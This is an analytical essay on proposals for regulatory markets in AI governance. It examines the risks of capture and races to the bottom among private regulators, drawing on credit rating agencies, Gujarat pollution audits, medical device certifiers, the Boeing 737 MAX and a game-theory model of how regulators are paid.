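# Critiques of regulatory markets for AI: capture and races among private regulators

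## How the proposed market works and what it assumes

In a regulatory market, a government licenses private regulators, which compete for clients, and requires companies to buy regulatory services from them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose such markets for artificial intelligence. Under their plan, the government decides what regulation has to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators work out how to achieve it. A regulator that depends on fees from the companies it regulates may go easy on them. Critics also doubt that governments could supervise such regulators, and ask who would be accountable if one failed to prevent a disaster. Hadfield and Clark raise several of these objections themselves.

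Hadfield first set out the idea in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, as a way for law to keep up with a global economy. Two years later she and Clark, who both then had posts at OpenAI, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint first released in December 2019. The preprint works through the case of commercial drones whose AI models an attacker can fool with doctored inputs, and it contains their longest discussion of good and bad precedents. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) cut the two worst precedents to a paragraph and built the argument around two "deficits" in existing AI governance. The current version, also titled *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), appeared in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in the winter of 2026. In it they kept the mechanism almost word for word, added an example about frontier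 models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and conceded more about what the scheme cannot do. Hadfield disclosed in the 2023 paper that she was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI. Both authors have had ties to companies that the scheme would regulate, which does not make their argument wrong but is relevant to a debate about capture.

### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark use the term "technical deficit" for the lack of usable detail in AI rules. Laws and guidelines require a system to be fair or robust, but leave developers to guess which of several incompatible statistical measures of fairness counts. Canada's toy rules, by contrast, are specific. A plush toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI law has few rules like this. China comes closest, with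 a standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it ought to answer, though the standard's effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown.

Part of the trouble is that the developers of frontier models hold knowledge that regulators need. A government laboratory can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it. But Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that these developers keep their methods and user data secret, and that academic researchers cannot afford to build comparable models.

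Most governments respond by handing the detail to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This creates the democratic deficit, in which private actors who answer to no electorate make political choices. Most of the experts on ISO committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. ISO also sells its standards; Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a licence that forbade sharing. Opening up the committees would not satisfy Hadfield and Clark. Engineers can settle a safety standard for riverboat boilers among themselves because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but legislatures, regulators and courts should decide what counts as discrimination by a hiring algorithm.

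In a regulatory market, government decides the political questions and leaves the technical ones to competing private regulators. Competition is meant to encourage investment in the new technology that Hadfield and Clark expect AI regulation to need, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. They doubt that public agencies will invent this technology, even if they manage to hire the engineers, because "this is just not what the public sector is good at."

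### The mechanism

The government first sets outcomes, which can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate, or principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, must then show that their methods achieve these outcomes to get a licence. The government licenses several regulators in each field.

The law then requires the regulated companies, called targets, to sign a contract with a licensed regulator. A target picks its regulator and can switch later. The contract and a government authorisation give the private regulator the power to write requirements, check compliance and collect fines. Its tools may go well beyond written rules. Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator of self-driving cars that takes data from the vehicles, uses machine learning to spot risky behaviour, and perhaps modifies the cars' algorithms itself. Hadfield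 writes that a target in good standing with its regulator is also in good standing with the government. A target that has no regulator faces penalties.

From then on, the government mostly monitors the regulators. It might calculate how much each regulator contributes to excess accidents, audit random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, or have its own attackers test a security regime that a regulator has approved. A regulator that fails these tests risks losing its licence or having conditions attached to it. Having several licensees also matters because a government can credibly threaten to close one regulator only if that regulator's clients can switch to another.

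The most similar American institution is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules, whereas the government in Hadfield and Clark's proposal would measure private regulators' results.

### Red-teaming for bioweapon risk

The 2026 article applies these ideas to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. AI companies already red-team their models and hire outsiders to help. In 2023, for example, Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to examine whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons. But the companies themselves decide what counts as a pass.

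In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government announces a date by which every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. It also sets up an expert group to run the licensing. Because the science is young, the group starts with the principle that a licensee's work must warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make the model help non-state actors produce listed bioterror toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean. They give applicants early guidance, judge the first batch of applications, and re-examine the licensees' technology and performance, fairly often at first. Over time they refine the principle into further requirements or numbers. Nonprofits that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, might grow with philanthropic money or become investor-backed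 start-ups.

A government can compare regulators by counting their clients' car crashes, but not by counting bioweapon attacks, which are so rare that a lax regulator's clients will have the same record as a strict one's, possibly for years. So the expert group has to judge whether the red-teamers' methods deserve confidence, which takes much of the expertise that governments are supposed to lack. Hadfield argues that overseeing regulators takes a different kind, or perhaps amount, of technical capacity than regulating developers directly, because governments can evaluate results without knowing how to produce them. This argument is persuasive for car crashes but much less so for bioweapon attacks. The group could check a licensee's work by attacking models the licensee had already passed, much as the authors suggest for drones. That would catch gross laxity, provided the group's attackers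 were about as good as the licensee's.

### What the licence has to do

The design rests on the claim that regulators compete for targets on cost and efficiency, but not on quality, meaning how far they achieve public goals. Each regulator must prove its quality to get a licence and go on proving it to retain the licence. Every version of the proposal since 2019 has made this claim. Clark and Hadfield loosen it a little in their drone example, where a regulator might win clients through a reputation for safety, or the government might reward better methods with temporary exclusive access to part of the market. Both are ways of competing above the minimum that the licence sets. The danger is that regulators might compete by falling below it. If the government can measure quality, a regulator can undercut its rivals only by finding a cheaper way to the same result. Otherwise, the government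 cannot tell a cheaper method from a laxer one, and the target saves money either way.

The usual objections describe what happens when part of this market fails. If audits don't detect differences in quality, regulators can win clients by being lenient, which starts a race to the bottom. If a regulator depends on a few clients for its income and information, it may serve them instead of the public, which is regulatory capture. If the government lacks the money, skill or will to inspect regulators and revoke licences, its oversight won't deter them. And if certification excuses the developer while nobody can hold the private regulator or the government responsible either, victims of a failure face an accountability gap.

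Hadfield and Clark discuss leniency, capture and weak oversight at some length, and cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings. On capture, Hadfield replies that a private regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government determines that it has failed. This depends on the government detecting the failure, and Hadfield acknowledges that the integrity of the model "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the regulators.

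### Too few developers

Even if the government did its part perfectly, private regulators would have few potential clients, because few companies build frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged this problem in 2019 and have repeated the point in nearly the same words since. They write that competition will be difficult to sustain where only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some of them, or it will stop investing in better methods.

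To explain why oversight might become easier, Hadfield and Clark picture 1,000 AI companies and five or ten regulators, which gives each regulator 100 to 200 clients. With six frontier developers instead, five regulators would have about one client each. A regulator in that position depends on keeping its client, and both sides know it when they argue over a failed test. With only one or two regulators the dependence eases, but the government can hardly revoke a licence, because the clients would have nowhere else to go. The bioweapon example is a market of this kind, though Hadfield and Clark do not return to it when they discuss scale.

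The proposed remedies are competition law, limits on market share, lower switching costs and a global market. Competition law can stop regulators from colluding or forming a monopoly, and a limit on market share can stop one regulator from crowding out the rest, but neither gives regulators more clients to compete for. A limit can even do harm. If there were three developers of equal size, a cap of 40 per cent would prevent any regulator from having more than one client.

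Making it easier to switch regulators is more promising. Clark and Hadfield suggest that a regulator should have to hand over its test sets and results when a target leaves. Their example is legal services in England and Wales, where a government-appointed board has overseen a group of approved regulators (nine at the time of the preprint) since the Legal Services Act of 2007, in a scheme close to the one they propose. These regulators barely compete, because each regulates by professional title and the training for each title is too long for an individual lawyer to realistically switch. Little regulatory innovation followed. Clark and Hadfield think better design would have solved this fairly easily, and they may be right. But easy switching has a drawback in a small market, because targets can leave a regulator for being strict as well as for being expensive.

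The last of the four remedies, a global market, is the only one that brings in new clients. Private regulators would hold licences from many governments, each with its own required outcomes. Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with seven regulators of facial recognition. One country licenses all seven, another rejects the one that relies on human review panels, and a third rejects the three that only audit training data. A company picks a regulator whose licences cover the countries where it wants to sell.

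A similar system already exists for medical devices. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one private auditor's report. Clark and Hadfield say that participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when the programme had 14 auditing organisations, or nearly 200 manufacturers for each. Governments write the programme's standards, so it tests scale and joint oversight more than private rule-making.

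Frontier AI has few developers, and the leading ones already sell across borders, so a licence in one more country often brings a regulator no new client. Chinese developers would enlarge the pool, and one regulator could in principle hold licences from both the American and Chinese governments, since the scheme does not require them to agree on standards. But a Chinese laboratory seems unlikely to open its models to a red-teaming firm that answers to the American government, or an American laboratory to one that answers to the Chinese government. Hadfield and Clark also noted in 2023 that if regulators operate globally and countries rely on one another to check them, governments as a whole may spend too little on checking.

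The papers contain two better answers to this objection, although they do not present them as such. The first is to license regulators to cover more kinds of company. Targets in the drone example may include companies that use drones as well as those that build them, and by the same logic a firm that red-teams frontier models could earn most of its income from the many businesses that deploy them. The second is to fund regulators partly through donations. Hadfield allows for nonprofit regulators that combine fees with donations, as hospitals and universities do. Such a regulator could survive on two or three clients and would depend on them less, but it would also face less of the competitive pressure that was the reason for having a market. The objection therefore still mostly holds for frontier models. It is much weaker in fields such as AI for hiring or banking, where there are many targets,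 and Hadfield and Clark have never claimed that the scheme suits every setting.

### The Toronto workshop

On 15 April 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto hosted 33 experts in Toronto to consider whether governments could put the scheme into practice. *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (2025), a Hill Times opinion piece by Hadfield, the institute's first director, lists participants from government, large technology companies, AI assurance firms, nonprofits and universities. Hadfield has since continued the practical work, giving a keynote in February 2026 at a Paris workshop on independent verification organisations, the form in which American legislators have taken up the idea. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes the event.

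The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports that the Toronto group concluded that the foundations are in place but three areas need more work. Governments need clear goals for safe AI, stronger technical expertise and more responsive procedures. The market needs licensing systems, insurance and clear guidance. Pilot projects should then test the approach in real settings and refine the tools for licensing and evaluation.

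This is modest evidence of feasibility. The institute's example of progress is an outside evaluation of a customer service tool, which the telecommunications company TELUS carried out with the firm Armilla AI. The two companies did this on their own initiative, so the case shows that firms can sell AI testing but does not show whether a government can police the sellers. None of the three areas concerns the number of clients. A licensing agency would also need the goals and expertise that the participants found lacking in government before its licence could guarantee quality.

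## Credit rating agencies and the race to lower standards

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. John Moody introduced the scale for railroad bonds in 1909, and for decades investors paid for the grades. The American government later came to rely on these private firms' judgments without supervising the firms, which Clark and Hadfield treat as a warning for their own proposal.

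In the 1930s, regulators barred banks from buying bonds that rating agencies judged speculative. In 1973, the SEC tied the capital that a securities broker must hold to ratings from a small group of approved agencies, including Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds soon used the same group's ratings. In the same decade, the agencies stopped charging investors and began charging issuers, the companies and public bodies whose bonds they rated. An issuer now needed a good rating to sell to many regulated buyers, so it was paying for access to these buyers as well as for the agency's opinion.

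The SEC set up no oversight in 1973 to check whether ratings deserved this role, and it shielded approved agencies from lawsuits by people who had relied on their ratings. Courts accepted the agencies' argument that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Orange County in California received top ratings for a bond issue a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and Enron's ratings stayed high until shortly before it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which required agencies to register and let the SEC suspend any that lacked the resources to produce ratings with integrity. But the Act preserved the liability shield and forbade the SEC to regulate "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them, so the SEC could not suspend an agency for using a lenient method.

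Two years later the agencies cut whole classes of mortgage securities from AAA to junk almost overnight. Partnoy (2017) writes in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* that scholars and regulators generally consider the agencies' failures central to the crisis. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called them "key enablers of the financial meltdown." In 2010 Congress created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to review every agency each year. Clark and Hadfield, drawing on Partnoy, object that the office's public reports do not name the agencies that broke the rules, that it cannot bring cases itself, and that the SEC has in effect restored the protection from lawsuits that Congress took away.

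Before 2008, then, the agencies' ratings had legal force, but government did not require the agencies to achieve any particular result. They formed a regulatory market without its main safeguard, the licence that is supposed to set the required quality. The failure of this market shows that the safeguard is necessary. It is harder to judge whether the safeguard would be sufficient, and cases with at least some oversight provide better evidence on that.

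### How a client's choice lowers standards

A bond issuer chooses and pays its rating agency and can take its next deal to another, so it can hire whichever agencies offer the most favourable ratings. *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011) describes how this works for banks that sell commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are bonds backed by loans on offices, shops and hotels.

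Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares competition among rating agencies to an auction in which each agency bids the standard it will require for a AAA rating. Published ratings then come out too high for two reasons. First, agencies make honest mistakes in both directions, and issuers hire those that err on the generous side. Second, agencies understand this and relax their standards to win the work. When rivals do the same, the result is a race to the bottom.

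Capture can also arise from the same powers after the contract is signed. A private regulator that wants to renew the contract has a reason to interpret a doubtful result in the client's favor, and the client can point to a more lenient rival. The most lenient licensed regulator therefore affects how strict all the others can be without losing clients.

Economists usually expect concern for reputation to keep agencies from lowering their standards, since a rating that nobody trusts is worth little to an issuer. Reputation is a weaker check when the law requires issuers to buy a rating. In a regulatory market, a licence from a lenient regulator is worth as much to a regulated company as one from a strict regulator, unless the company's customers or insurers can tell the difference.

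### S&P's return to the mortgage market

S&P accidentally provided an unusually clean test of these incentives. In July 2011, after questions from investors, it discovered that it was using conflicting methods to rate "fusion" CMBS, which combine a few large loans with many small ones. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close, and the deal was off for weeks. For more than a year afterward, no issuer hired S&P to rate a fusion deal. In September 2012 S&P published new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion, and some people in the market called them lenient. Within weeks JP Morgan hired S&P for a fusion deal. It also hired three other agencies, which some investors took as a sign that the bank wanted to calm worries about S&P.

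*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) compares S&P's rating of each slice of 153 fusion deals between 2008 and 2014 with the ratings that Moody's and Fitch gave the same slice. Because the agencies were rating the same loans, any difference had to come from the agencies. Before the 2011 mistake, S&P had agreed with the other two on every slice. Afterwards its ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. Without the slices that every agency rated AAA, where S&P could not have given a higher rating, the gap was between a fifth and a quarter of a notch.

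Baghai and Becker found that S&P was more generous where more money was at stake, with issuers that had an above-median share of the market and on deals of above-median size. They found no clear effect for smaller issuers and deals. S&P also did not become more generous than its rivals on other types of CMBS, where it had not lost its clients.

Clark and Hadfield cite this research as evidence that private regulators without strong oversight may compete by lowering their standards, and they write that S&P recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings. But Baghai and Becker found that S&P won back only part of its market share, and they could not confirm that the higher ratings were the reason, because S&P may also have changed its fees or contract terms. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), the published version, likewise says only that the easier standards "coincided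 with a partial recovery" in its abstract. The effect was also small, which they suggest may mean that short-term commercial interests do only modest damage to ratings. The research is good evidence that an agency short of clients became more lenient towards the clients that mattered most, but much weaker evidence of how far standards would fall if every agency did the same.

In January 2015 the SEC barred S&P from rating fusion CMBS for twelve months, and S&P paid about $58 million to settle the charges. The ban resembles the suspended licence that Hadfield and Clark have in mind, and other agencies were available to take over the work. But the penalty came more than two years after S&P published the new criteria, and the charges concerned misleading statements about its methods and poor internal controls. It is easier to prove that an agency misdescribed its methods than that the methods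 were too lenient.

### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat had something closer to a licensing system. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly emissions audit, and the plants discussed here hired and paid private firms to do it. The state's pollution board recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

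These safeguards achieved little. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below that limit, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

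Duflo and colleagues then changed the auditors' incentives in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers rechecked a random 20 per cent of these auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

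Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. However, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average fall.

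The trial cannot show which of the changes caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. If the researchers had only raised the fee, a plant could have paid the auditor a bribe on top. The bonuses for accuracy may have helped, since the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began in the second year. But the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise.

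The Gujarat results are strong evidence that a certificate and a threat of removal are not enough when the government rarely checks, and that auditors behave much better when they face checks and no longer depend on the client. Nobody tested frequent checks on auditors who still depend on the client. That gap matters for Hadfield and Clark's scheme, which would let clients choose and pay their regulators and rely on government checks to keep those regulators honest. Frequent checks with a real risk of losing the licence might be enough, particularly for something as easy to remeasure as smoke from a chimney, but few of the results that governments want from AI companies are that easy to measure.

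### Lessons and replies

Clark and Hadfield draw three lessons from the rating agencies. First, government needs the budget to oversee private regulators and the ability to resist capture itself. Second, it has to protect competition, if necessary by limiting market share. Moody's and S&P dominate the ratings market even though ten agencies are approved. Third, government must be able to carry out a threat to remove a regulator's licence. This was hardly possible with the big rating agencies because so many laws and contracts depended on their ratings.

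The lessons about oversight and licences fit the Gujarat record well. The pollution board could strike auditors off, but it considered their reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The evidence on whether competition helps is more mixed. In earlier research that Baghai and Becker summarise, corporate bond ratings became inflated and less precise as competition increased, but insurance ratings improved after a challenger took on a monopoly. After the financial crisis, S&P relaxed its standards in a segment that had seven or eight competitors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, which competed until the price of an audit was below the cost of doing one. Breaking up a duopoly of lenient regulators may just produce more lenient regulators. Competition helps when the government can already tell good work from bad, so a government should improve its oversight before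 it licenses many regulators.

Outside critics raised the problem of capture early. National Magazine's *A new model for regulating AI* quotes the technology lawyer Maya Medeiros, who called capture "a real risk" and said the regulators' independence "is not visible here." Clark and Hadfield had raised the risk themselves, and they offer two replies besides the threat that a regulator could lose its licence. The first is that rival regulators have a reason to watch one another and expose any that cheat to gain market share. The second is that having several regulators gives the government several sources of data and expertise.

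A private regulator that notices a rival cheating can report it or copy it, and copying is more profitable if the government is unlikely to act. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues before the experiment that the audits were unreliable, but knowing about the problem had not led to a fix. Rivals would be more useful if the government rewarded well-founded complaints, for example by moving the cheating regulator's clients to other regulators. They would also need to see enough of one another's work to detect cheating, which may be difficult if AI companies insist on keeping test results secret.

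The reply about several sources of information is better, but it works only if regulators examine some of the same companies. Baghai and Becker could detect S&P's leniency only because Moody's and Fitch had rated the same securities. In a regulatory market each company normally has one regulator, so each regulator would give the government data about different companies. If one regulator's clients had better results, they might simply be safer companies. To check, the government could pay a second regulator to re-examine a random sample of the first one's clients, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark do not require this, but it would fit easily into their scheme and make their reply much stronger.

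*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) offers another reply to concerns about a race to the bottom, arguing that companies will accept demanding voluntary standards because they fear heavier government regulation otherwise. That fear may restrain an industry that can act together, but it does less to restrain a single private regulator, which gains clients by relaxing its standards and shares the consequences of a government crackdown with all its competitors. The threat did not work well on the rating agencies either, since Congress waited until 2006 to legislate and then prohibited the SEC from regulating their methods.

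### The switching dilemma

Hadfield and Clark rely on clients being able to switch regulators easily, both for competition and to make the threat of closing a bad regulator credible. Easy switching also makes a client's threat to leave more believable.

Rating agencies show how strong the threat of losing clients can be. An issuer chooses its agencies anew for every deal, so it can easily drop one. When S&P held up a deal by withdrawing its ratings in 2011, it immediately lost the entire fusion market. S&P had made a real mistake and investors were angry too, so this was not simply punishment for being strict. Still, a private regulator deciding whether to delay an AI model's release over a doubtful test result would have reason to fear a similar loss.

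Forcing clients to switch does not solve the problem. Gujarat required plants to change auditors after three years, but false reporting was still common, presumably because the next auditor wanted the work as much as the last one. The experiment went further by taking the choice of auditor away from the plants, but the average fee nearly doubled. Part of the increase paid for measurements that auditors had previously skipped, so some of the apparent savings from competition had come from incomplete audits.

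A government may be able to keep most of the benefit by restricting when clients can change regulators. For its threat to revoke a licence to be credible, clients only need to be able to move when their regulator loses its licence. Only competition on cost requires them to be free to move at other times, so the government could restrict that freedom without weakening its threat. It could, for instance, set fixed contract terms or stop a client from leaving during a dispute over a failed test. Clark and Hadfield's proposal that regulators hand over test results when a client leaves would also help, if the government received a copy. The new regulator could not then claim ignorance of a failure, and the government could look for clients that tend to leave after one. All this would make the market less competitive, though it is hard to say how much without trying it.

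### Medical device certifiers

Clark and Hadfield's more hopeful example is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, the shared audit scheme for manufacturers. The manufacturer pays the auditor, as in the other cases, but government assessors supervise the auditors and accompany them on some visits. Clark and Hadfield expect less capture than in finance or aviation, because an auditor that captured one government would still have to capture the rest, and because an auditor that lost its authorisation would lose a global business. They also wrote that it was "too early to assess" whether the programme worked.

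The penalty of losing a global business is a real advantage. The argument about several governments is weaker because it concerns auditors capturing governments, but a manufacturer that wants a lenient report needs to win over only one auditor, and all the participating countries will then accept the result.

Europe has a longer record with a similar arrangement. Under EU law, national governments designate private certifiers, called notified bodies, to approve riskier medical devices. A manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier, which can be in another country. Once the certifier approves the device, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the EU. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for its breast implants. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone.

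The Court of Justice of the European Union described the certifier's role in a 2017 judgment, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The court held that EU law imposed no general duty on certifiers to make surprise visits, inspect business records or have devices tested, although a certifier had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

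The PIP case shows that a government-approved certifier could monitor a manufacturer for ten years and miss a basic fraud without breaking any general duty to look for one. It does not prove that TÜV Rheinland went easy on a client to keep its fees, because PIP deceived it. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The accompanied visits in the single-audit programme test the auditor instead. They can show that an auditor is competent, but an auditor who knows that government officials are present has a strong reason to be more thorough than usual.

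## The Boeing 737 MAX and the government's capacity to oversee

Medical device makers have to hire an outside certifier, but Boeing could use its own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, had delegated much of the checking to the company. In 2018 and 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing all 346 people on board. The crashes led to a 20-month worldwide grounding, NBC San Diego reported.

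Clark and Hadfield use the 737 MAX crashes as their second cautionary example, after the credit rating agencies. The SEC had little power over how the agencies rated bonds, whereas the FAA had legal authority over Boeing, an office devoted to the company and a schedule of audits. The Boeing case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a government has the power to oversee private checkers but lacks the staff or the will to use it.

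### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The FAA has delegated work to companies in some form since 1956. Under one older arrangement, it appointed individual engineers who were paid by the manufacturer but reported directly to the FAA. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which all delegated companies had to join by November 2009. The FAA now authorises a unit inside the company, and the company selects and manages its members. FAA staff complete a checklist on each unit every year and audit the unit every two years.

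The FAA could hardly have done all the work itself. In *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General counted about 950 FAA engineers and inspectors for more than 1,600 manufacturers. One aircraft maker approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions on its own planes.

But the FAA did little to oversee the people who did work on its behalf. In the 2014 fiscal year, one inspector responsible for nearly 400 people doing delegated manufacturing work reviewed 9 of them. The Office of Inspector General's statistician put an adequate sample at almost 60. The inspector blamed limited resources and travel constraints. On the six oversight teams that the auditors examined, 70 of 159 engineers and inspectors did not complete the minimum number of inspections. At parts suppliers, the FAA oversaw only 4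 per cent of the people who did certification work for it.

These figures cover the whole programme, not just Boeing. Boeing was the only company with its own FAA oversight office, which had about 40 staff. The FAA had left this office out of its staffing model, so it did not know whether 40 people were enough.

The inspections that did take place often dealt with trivial matters. About half of the 123 findings from audits of five companies concerned minor issues, such as a technical document that gave a company's marketing name instead of its official one. In another case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to settle an issue over informal notes left in a project folder. Only one of the six oversight offices used data to decide where to look.

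Clark and Hadfield also describe earlier warnings. A 2011 investigation found 45 cases in which the FAA had failed to catch faults in the certification of safety systems. In one case, nobody could show that critical tests of a new engine component had taken place. In 2012 investigators confirmed that FAA managers had overruled their own staff, who wanted to remove an administrator of Boeing's unit. The staff thought their managers were too close to Boeing.

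After the crashes, the Office of Inspector General examined the approval of the plane's flight-control software, which investigators had linked to both accidents. Its 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The auditors had criticised the FAA in 2015 for lacking risk-based oversight, and it had still not adopted it. The FAA accepted all 14 new recommendations, but the auditors doubted that its existing oversight could spot the next serious problem at Boeing's unit.

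### What an independent regulator would change

Boeing's checkers worked for Boeing, so the programme was self-regulation, not a regulatory market. Clark and Hadfield cite press reports that Boeing managers discouraged employees from reporting problems with the software. They imagine that one or more manufacturers had instead spun out a safety start-up. The FAA would oversee the start-up, which would have to guarantee a set outcome: that new aircraft were safe and that a typical pilot could learn to fly them within a day of study. The start-up would then have a reason to test the software on real pilots, and its staff would not take orders from managers who wanted the plane approved quickly.

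That is an improvement, because Boeing can't fire an outside engineer who finds a fault. But the start-up could still lose Boeing as a client. If it had spun out of Boeing, it would probably also employ former Boeing engineers and earn most of its income from Boeing. Boeing could not give the start-up direct orders, but the start-up would still face the commercial pressure that made rating agencies and pollution auditors lenient.

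Replacing Boeing's own unit with an independent start-up also wouldn't improve the FAA's oversight. An inspector who reviews 9 people out of 400 will miss as much at the start-up as at Boeing's unit. The start-up's incentive to test the software properly depends on the FAA noticing if it doesn't. Clark and Hadfield accept this, and conclude from the case that any such scheme needs adequate government oversight, with funding that matches the true cost of regulation.

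### Paying regulators to be vigilant

How much oversight is adequate depends partly on how regulators are paid. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with a game-theory model of a regulatory market for AI. Each regulator first chooses between high quality, which means paying for good staff and tools, and low quality. AI companies see the choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely or cut corners. Cutting corners makes a company more likely to beat its rivals to market, but it risks a disaster.

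In the most important case, companies behave safely if their regulator is high-quality and cut corners if it is not. Being high-quality costs a regulator 1 unit more. A high-quality regulator detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a low-quality regulator never does. The government can pay regulators 1.2 units per company in one of two ways.

The first is a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches, which means the government pays only for results. When a regulator invests in quality, its companies behave safely and it has nobody to catch, so it spends 1 and earns nothing. A low-quality regulator also earns nothing but spends nothing. Regulators therefore choose low quality, and companies cut corners. A larger bounty would not help, because a regulator that deters all unsafe conduct never collects it.

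The second is what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. Now a high-quality regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2. A low-quality regulator loses the payment because its companies cut corners and it doesn't catch them. High quality is the better choice whenever the payment is greater than 1.

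Even then, some regulators in the simulations remain low-quality. If companies get into the habit of behaving safely whatever their regulator does, a low-quality regulator keeps the full 1.2 while a high-quality one keeps only 0.2. Regulators then cut their spending, and unsafe conduct can return.

All this assumes that the government notices every miss. Bova and colleagues write that it must be able to monitor AI companies independently, but they do not calculate what happens if it sometimes fails. The calculation is a simple addition to their model. Let *g* be the payment and *q* the chance that the government notices a miss. A high-quality regulator still earns *g* − 1. A low-quality regulator now keeps its payment whenever the government notices nothing, so on average it earns *g*(1 − *q*). High quality pays only if

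*g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *gq* > 1.

With a payment of 1.2, *q* has to be above 0.83. The table shows a regulator's average profit when companies adjust their conduct to its quality.

| Payment scheme | High quality | Low quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty of 1.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment of 1.2, government notices every miss | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment of 1.2, government notices half of all misses (added to the model) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

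A government has to pay more than 2 if it notices only half of all misses, and more than 10 if it notices a tenth. The FAA inspector's 9 reviews covered about 2 per cent of the people responsible for delegated work. That gives little reason to think *q* is near 83 per cent, although the two figures are not equivalent, because a single review can expose a problem that affects everyone.

The threat of losing a licence makes the requirement less strict, because a regulator then risks its future profits as well as one payment. If it expects ten more contracts at a profit of 0.2 each, it has 3.2 at stake, and *q* only has to exceed about 0.31. But price competition tends to reduce those future profits, and a regulator that barely breaks even has little future profit to lose. A market that greatly lowers the cost of regulation may therefore need more government inspection.

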